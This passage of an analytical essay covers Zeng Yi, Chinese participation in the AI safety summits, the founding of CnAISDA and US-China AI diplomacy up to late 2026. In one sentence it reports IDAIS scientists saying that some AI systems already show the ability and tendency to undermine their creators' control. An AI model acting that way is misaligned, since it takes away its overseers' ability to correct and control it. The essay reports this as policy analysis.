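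Zeng proposes an "enduring, inclusive, community-driven AI Safety Process" that no single country or organisation owns. Academia, industry, civil society and governments would all contribute, and credible intergovernmental organisations would coordinate the work and keep it stable. He adds that safety is only one part of AI governance and that people should consider it together with AI's development and use.

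The essay does not explain who would belong to the process, who would pay for it or what it could require of a company. This is a large gap because governments would need to enforce the audits and registration in the IDAIS statement. Intergovernmental organisations also depend on their members, so if a new government loses interest in safety, its representatives will too.

Later events partly support his worry. Within weeks, the Paris summit moved towards AI adoption, and the network of institutes later removed "safety" from its name. Yet the network had the same ten members in 2026 as at its launch. The cooperation survived the changes of government, but its declared purpose shifted, and nothing in Zeng's proposal would prevent this.

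IDAIS is probably the closest existing example of what he had in mind. Its scientists met in four cities between 2023 and 2025, and the organisation behind it takes no money from corporate AI labs. It does not depend on any one government to convene it, but it can only make recommendations.

### Can powerful AI also be safe?

In a short interview with CGTN in Paris in February 2025, Zeng said that many companies now choose not to talk about ethics and safety, which he called "completely wrong". He argued that developers can build very powerful AI and still keep it "really safe", a claim he called "scientifically solid", and he rejected the idea that safety and development hinder each other.

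The report by ap Dafydd gives no supporting study or example and names no event where Zeng spoke. The Paris Peace Forum's undated profile, *Zeng Yi*, lists him as a speaker, but the forum is a separate event. The interview therefore contains his only known public remark from the visit.

His claim could mean that powerful and safe AI is possible in principle, or that developers give up nothing in practice by making AI safe. The first is plausible, but no one has yet demonstrated it for the most capable systems. Zeng said in September 2024 that no country's AI could ensure absolute safety. The scientists who met for IDAIS in Shanghai in July 2025 went further, stating that some systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control.

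The second reading is harder to defend. If safety never competed with development, there would be little need to ask companies to reserve a third of their research budgets for it, as Zeng did by signing the 2023 statement. The Hugging Face investigation is a small practical example of the trade-off, since restrictions made the US models less useful to people trying to defend themselves. One case does not show how much usefulness is usually lost, and better-designed safeguards might reduce the loss.

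His criticism of companies would still apply, however, if safety cost money or reduced performance. Companies would then have more reason to cut corners, and the public would have more reason to want them to talk about safety.

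## How Chinese scientific participation was received

Journalists and analysts wrote a good deal about China's presence at the summits but very little about Zeng. Will Henshall profiled him for *Time* in September 2023. Two months later, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) quoted four analysts on China's role at Bletchley but did not mention Zeng. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* named the company's chief executive, Brian Tse, and the vice-minister who represented Beijing, but not Zeng, the Chinese Academy of Sciences scientist who had chaired a roundtable.

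ITPro did mention Zeng, but mainly treated his appeal for more cooperation as a bad sign for the declaration. Its reporter, Rory Bathgate, complained more broadly that each country was going its own way. The US had used the summit to announce its own institute, and British ministers talked about leading the world. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said recent EU, US and G7 texts all had more substance than the declaration.

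The declaration was thin, but Zeng's appeal is weak evidence of that, because he was an academic who had not agreed to the text on anyone's behalf, and academics often ask governments for more than those governments have promised. Bathgate also wrote that the summit ended without firm plans for sharing safety research, but ministers had agreed on the second day to nominate experts for a joint scientific report.

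### The dispute over the invitation

Wu Zhaohui, who represented the Chinese government, shared the stage at the opening session with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The UK government's list of 86 companies, research bodies and campaign groups included the Academy and three other Chinese organisations.

The argument over whether to invite China began well before the summit. The Independent, reporting the invitation, noted that relations were already tense after British police arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. On 11 September Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader sanctioned by China, told Channel 4 News in *‘I don’t believe [China] should be at the AI summit’* (2023) that he opposed China's attendance. He later said the government's stance "smells of appeasement" and that engagement made Britain look weak.

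Former prime minister Liz Truss wrote to Rishi Sunak in October asking him to withdraw China's invitation to the summit. Forrest and Devlin (2023) set out her reasons in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*. She argued that the Chinese state had used technology to oppress millions of people and regarded AI as a tool of state control and national security. Britain had already decided to remove the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network, and she thought the same concerns should have applied to the summit. She also did not expect China to honour any agreement it made there. According to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023), she wanted Sunak to work with allies instead.

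Her comparison with Huawei was not very strong, because a company that supplies network equipment may have access to it for years, while delegates attended a two-day summit. Her doubt about compliance was more serious, but the declaration contained few commitments that China could break.

Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who also wanted a tougher line on Beijing, thought the invitation was "broadly good news" but saw a risk that China would find out what everyone else was doing and then go its own way. There was some basis for this worry. Emran Mian, a senior official in the technology department, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in *Oral evidence* (2023) that British government researchers had presented early work to the roundtables, much of it not yet peer-reviewed. An MP asked for copies, and Mian promised to get back to the committee. But testing models for national security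 risks, probably the most sensitive subject, was left for a session without China.

Ministers defended the invitation in general terms. When an MP asked about its effect on national security, Scully replied for the technology department that the UK protects its institutions, aligns with its partners and engages with China where this serves the national interest (*China*, 2023). Sunak said there could be "no serious strategy" for AI without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers, but admitted he could not be completely sure China would come.

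*Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), published in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, blamed "anti-China forces" in London for damaging relations just as they were improving.

After the summit, Sunak claimed to have proved wrong both the critics who opposed inviting China and those who thought it would never agree to anything. He pointed out in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023) that every country represented had signed. This disproved the prediction that China would agree to nothing, but not Truss's expectation that it would sign things and then ignore them.

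### The closed session on the second day

Reuters first reported that Chinese representatives were not included in the second day of talks. China's science ministry said the next day that Wu had been present, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. He had not appeared in the official handshakes or the group photograph, and the ministry told journalists to ask the British why. A British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries.

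Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, explained the arrangement to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee six days after the summit ended. He said China had taken part fully in Donelan's meeting for ministers from all 28 countries, but was excluded from Sunak's session on model testing the same day because that session was for "like-minded" countries only. Clifford had helped to organise the summit, so he had reason to play down any quarrel, but his explanation fits what both governments had said.

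Clifford denied that there had been a disagreement and called the matter largely "a jurisdictional issue". He said Chinese AI companies did not serve customers outside China and Western ones did not serve customers inside it. This cannot be the whole reason, because Western companies had customers in India and Brazil, and the UK government listed neither country among the participants in Sunak's session. Clifford's other reason, that the participants shared values and a history of security cooperation, explains the guest list better.

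Later events have also weakened the jurisdictional argument. Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP on the committee, pointed out that Western companies and individuals might one day use Chinese AI. They now do. Hugging Face, for example, used a Zhipu model to investigate a break-in. Clifford thought China was unlikely ever to join the same testing regime, though he hoped the standards would become more alike.

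The exclusion left China out of the summit's most practical agreement, the one on testing models.

### How analysts judged China's presence

Concordia AI saw China's participation and its support for the declaration as signs of an "appetite in China to engage globally". Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, called the summit a major diplomatic breakthrough. Both had a stake in the summit's success. Concordia AI had attended, while Cuéllar had chaired a roundtable and was president of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank whose staff had helped prepare the summit. Cuéllar also wrote that China had signed the commitment to test models before release, but the official list of participants contradicts this.

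Writing for Carnegie a year after the summit, Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, considered the invitation to China politically difficult but correct. He reported that China's leaders repeatedly praised Bletchley, and that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to prevent a loss of human control over AI. This shows that Beijing valued the summit, though governments also have diplomatic reasons to praise a meeting that treated them as a leading power.

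Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, was much more sceptical. He told Henshall that anyone who saw the United States and China coming together at Bletchley would "miss the forest for the trees". Two weeks earlier, the US government had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Drexel also said American diplomats often complained that China puts its rivalry with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate change and space debris. Taking part in safety talks, he suggested, might simply give China time to develop its own AI.

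Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative replied that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1968 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, although their relations were bad. This precedent shows that rivals can cooperate on a narrow danger. But both countries already had nuclear weapons and wanted to keep them from others, whereas the United States was trying to hold China back in AI.

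Andrew Yao and other Chinese academics had just co-written a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel also suspected that they had cleared it with officials, since Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions. He was guessing, but if he was right, foreign readers should treat such papers as less independent and also as a better guide to what Beijing will tolerate.

### From the summits to CnAISDA

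*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) makes the most detailed argument that foreign meetings changed China's policy debate. It draws on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese media and party documents to explain the origins of CnAISDA.

According to Singer and colleagues, a small group of Chinese scientists began to worry about catastrophic risks in the late 2010s, while officials were mostly concerned with controlling AI systems' output. In 2023 prominent Chinese experts joined foreign colleagues in public warnings. Zeng signed a one-sentence statement from the US-based Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Singer and colleagues argue that such statements, together with the Chinese presence at Bletchley, made AI safety a legitimate subject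 for policy, though still less important than economic growth.

Chinese advocates of a national safety institute then had British and American ones to match. When Max Tegmark raised the idea at a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed it. A month later, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to compete to become the national institute, but the result in February 2025 was a coalition of existing organisations. Singer and colleagues think this spared the government from choosing between the rivals.

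At the time, CnAISDA appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, while the UK's institute had more than 100 full-time staff and a budget of about £50 million a year. CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad. It did not test models itself, although some of its members did.

Foreign institutes almost certainly influenced the form of CnAISDA, since a body that deals with them would have had little use before they existed.

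It is harder to show that foreign meetings made Chinese leaders take catastrophic risks seriously. China's science ministry had already published ethical norms in 2021 that called for AI to remain under human control. The party did not specify which AI risks it meant in its 2024 decision, and the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". Singer and colleagues themselves think the government backed CnAISDA mainly to take part in global governance. The summits may therefore have given Beijing a reason to join the discussion without changing its view of the danger.

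Company commitments are the best evidence that ideas from abroad spread to China. At the Seoul summit, AI developers including China's Zhipu promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. A Chinese industry alliance guided by the industry ministry later issued a domestic version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. This looks like a foreign idea adapted for use in China, although signing does not show that a company has changed how it tests its models.

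Singer and colleagues proposed that an early test of CnAISDA's influence would be whether top leaders engaged with frontier AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and whether concrete commitments followed. Li Qiang opened the conference, but Concordia AI's *Special Edition* described this as a continuation of high-level support, so his appearance is weak evidence of CnAISDA's influence.

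Carnegie lists Zeng as one of four notable figures involved in building CnAISDA, with Yao, Xue Lan and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. In June 2024 he announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". That September he showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. He therefore knew of the plan, or something very close to it, five months before the launch.

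This does not make Zeng the main founder of CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues place Tsinghua University at the centre of CnAISDA, which uses a Tsinghua address and telephone number. Beijing-AISI, which they liken to a safety institute for the city, may have been one of the rival bids for the national role, but they do not say that it was. They also do not trace CnAISDA to anything Zeng did at Bletchley.

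### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio in Paris

CnAISDA introduced itself in Paris with a document that went further on extreme risks than the summit's agenda. CnAISDA wanted the United Nations to be the central forum and safety institutes to share their methods. It also called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", and proposed that the international community be able to stop dangerous models from spreading.

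Fu argued for cooperation in person at a side event hosted by the Tony Blair Institute, where she shared a panel with Yoshua Bengio. The BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reported that she poked fun at the International AI Safety Report in front of him. According to Silicon UK's *International Tensions Surface At Paris AI Summit*, she thanked him for the report but said that it was "very, very long", at some 400 pages in Chinese, and that she had not finished it.

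Her more serious complaint was that relations between the United States and China were worsening just as the science was advancing, which made it harder to manage the risks together. She argued that the United States led in research and China in practical applications, so combining their strengths offered the best route to safe AI. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, published after the panel, Fu (2025) accused some countries of trying to close down platforms for cooperation.

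Fu and Bengio disagreed most clearly about open release. Fu accepted that it carried risks but said it helped people find and fix security flaws and fitted China's view that technology should benefit everyone. She found the completely opaque models of some large foreign companies more worrying. *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理*, published by Tsinghua CISS, the university centre that Fu leads, reports that Bengio worried about misuse but granted her point about finding flaws.

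Fu was thinking of researchers who inspect a model to make it safer, while Bengio was thinking of criminals who download it to do harm. CnAISDA's own proposal to stop dangerous models from spreading fits Bengio's position better, because it would be very hard to carry out once developers had released them openly. Zeng's doubts at Bletchley were also closer to Bengio's position.

### Official contact by late 2026

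Chinese and Western scientists kept meeting after Paris. At the fifth IDAIS meeting, in London in April 2026, participants including Yao and Bengio signed a declaration on attacks that use AI. They warned that, on current trends, groups with limited technical skills could acquire some state-level cyberattack methods within a year, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. They asked governments to work together against this and the misuse of AI in biology.

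Official links were slower to develop. By mid-2025, Singapore had worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on trying to break models' safeguards, and the UK's institute had contacted Chinese organisations, according to Singer and colleagues. The United States had put the Beijing academy on a trade blacklist. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea that autumn, around the time of a regional summit. In *AI Safety in China #23*, Concordia AI took the summit as a sign that the two countries might engage on AI.

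In September 2026, after another summit between the two countries, Washington announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel resembles an idea from Chinese and Western scientists, which Singer had recommended to the British government in 2024, for agreements on how national AI safety authorities would contact each other in an emergency. But Axios does not credit the scientists or the summit series, and officials could easily have thought of the channel themselves, because rival powers have used hotlines since the Cold War.

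Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

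The Chinese wording in Shenzhen closely matches the science ministry's 2021 ethical norms. Xue Lan chaired the advisory body that published those norms, so Chinese academics probably helped bring the idea into official language, but they did so in Beijing, two years before Bletchley.
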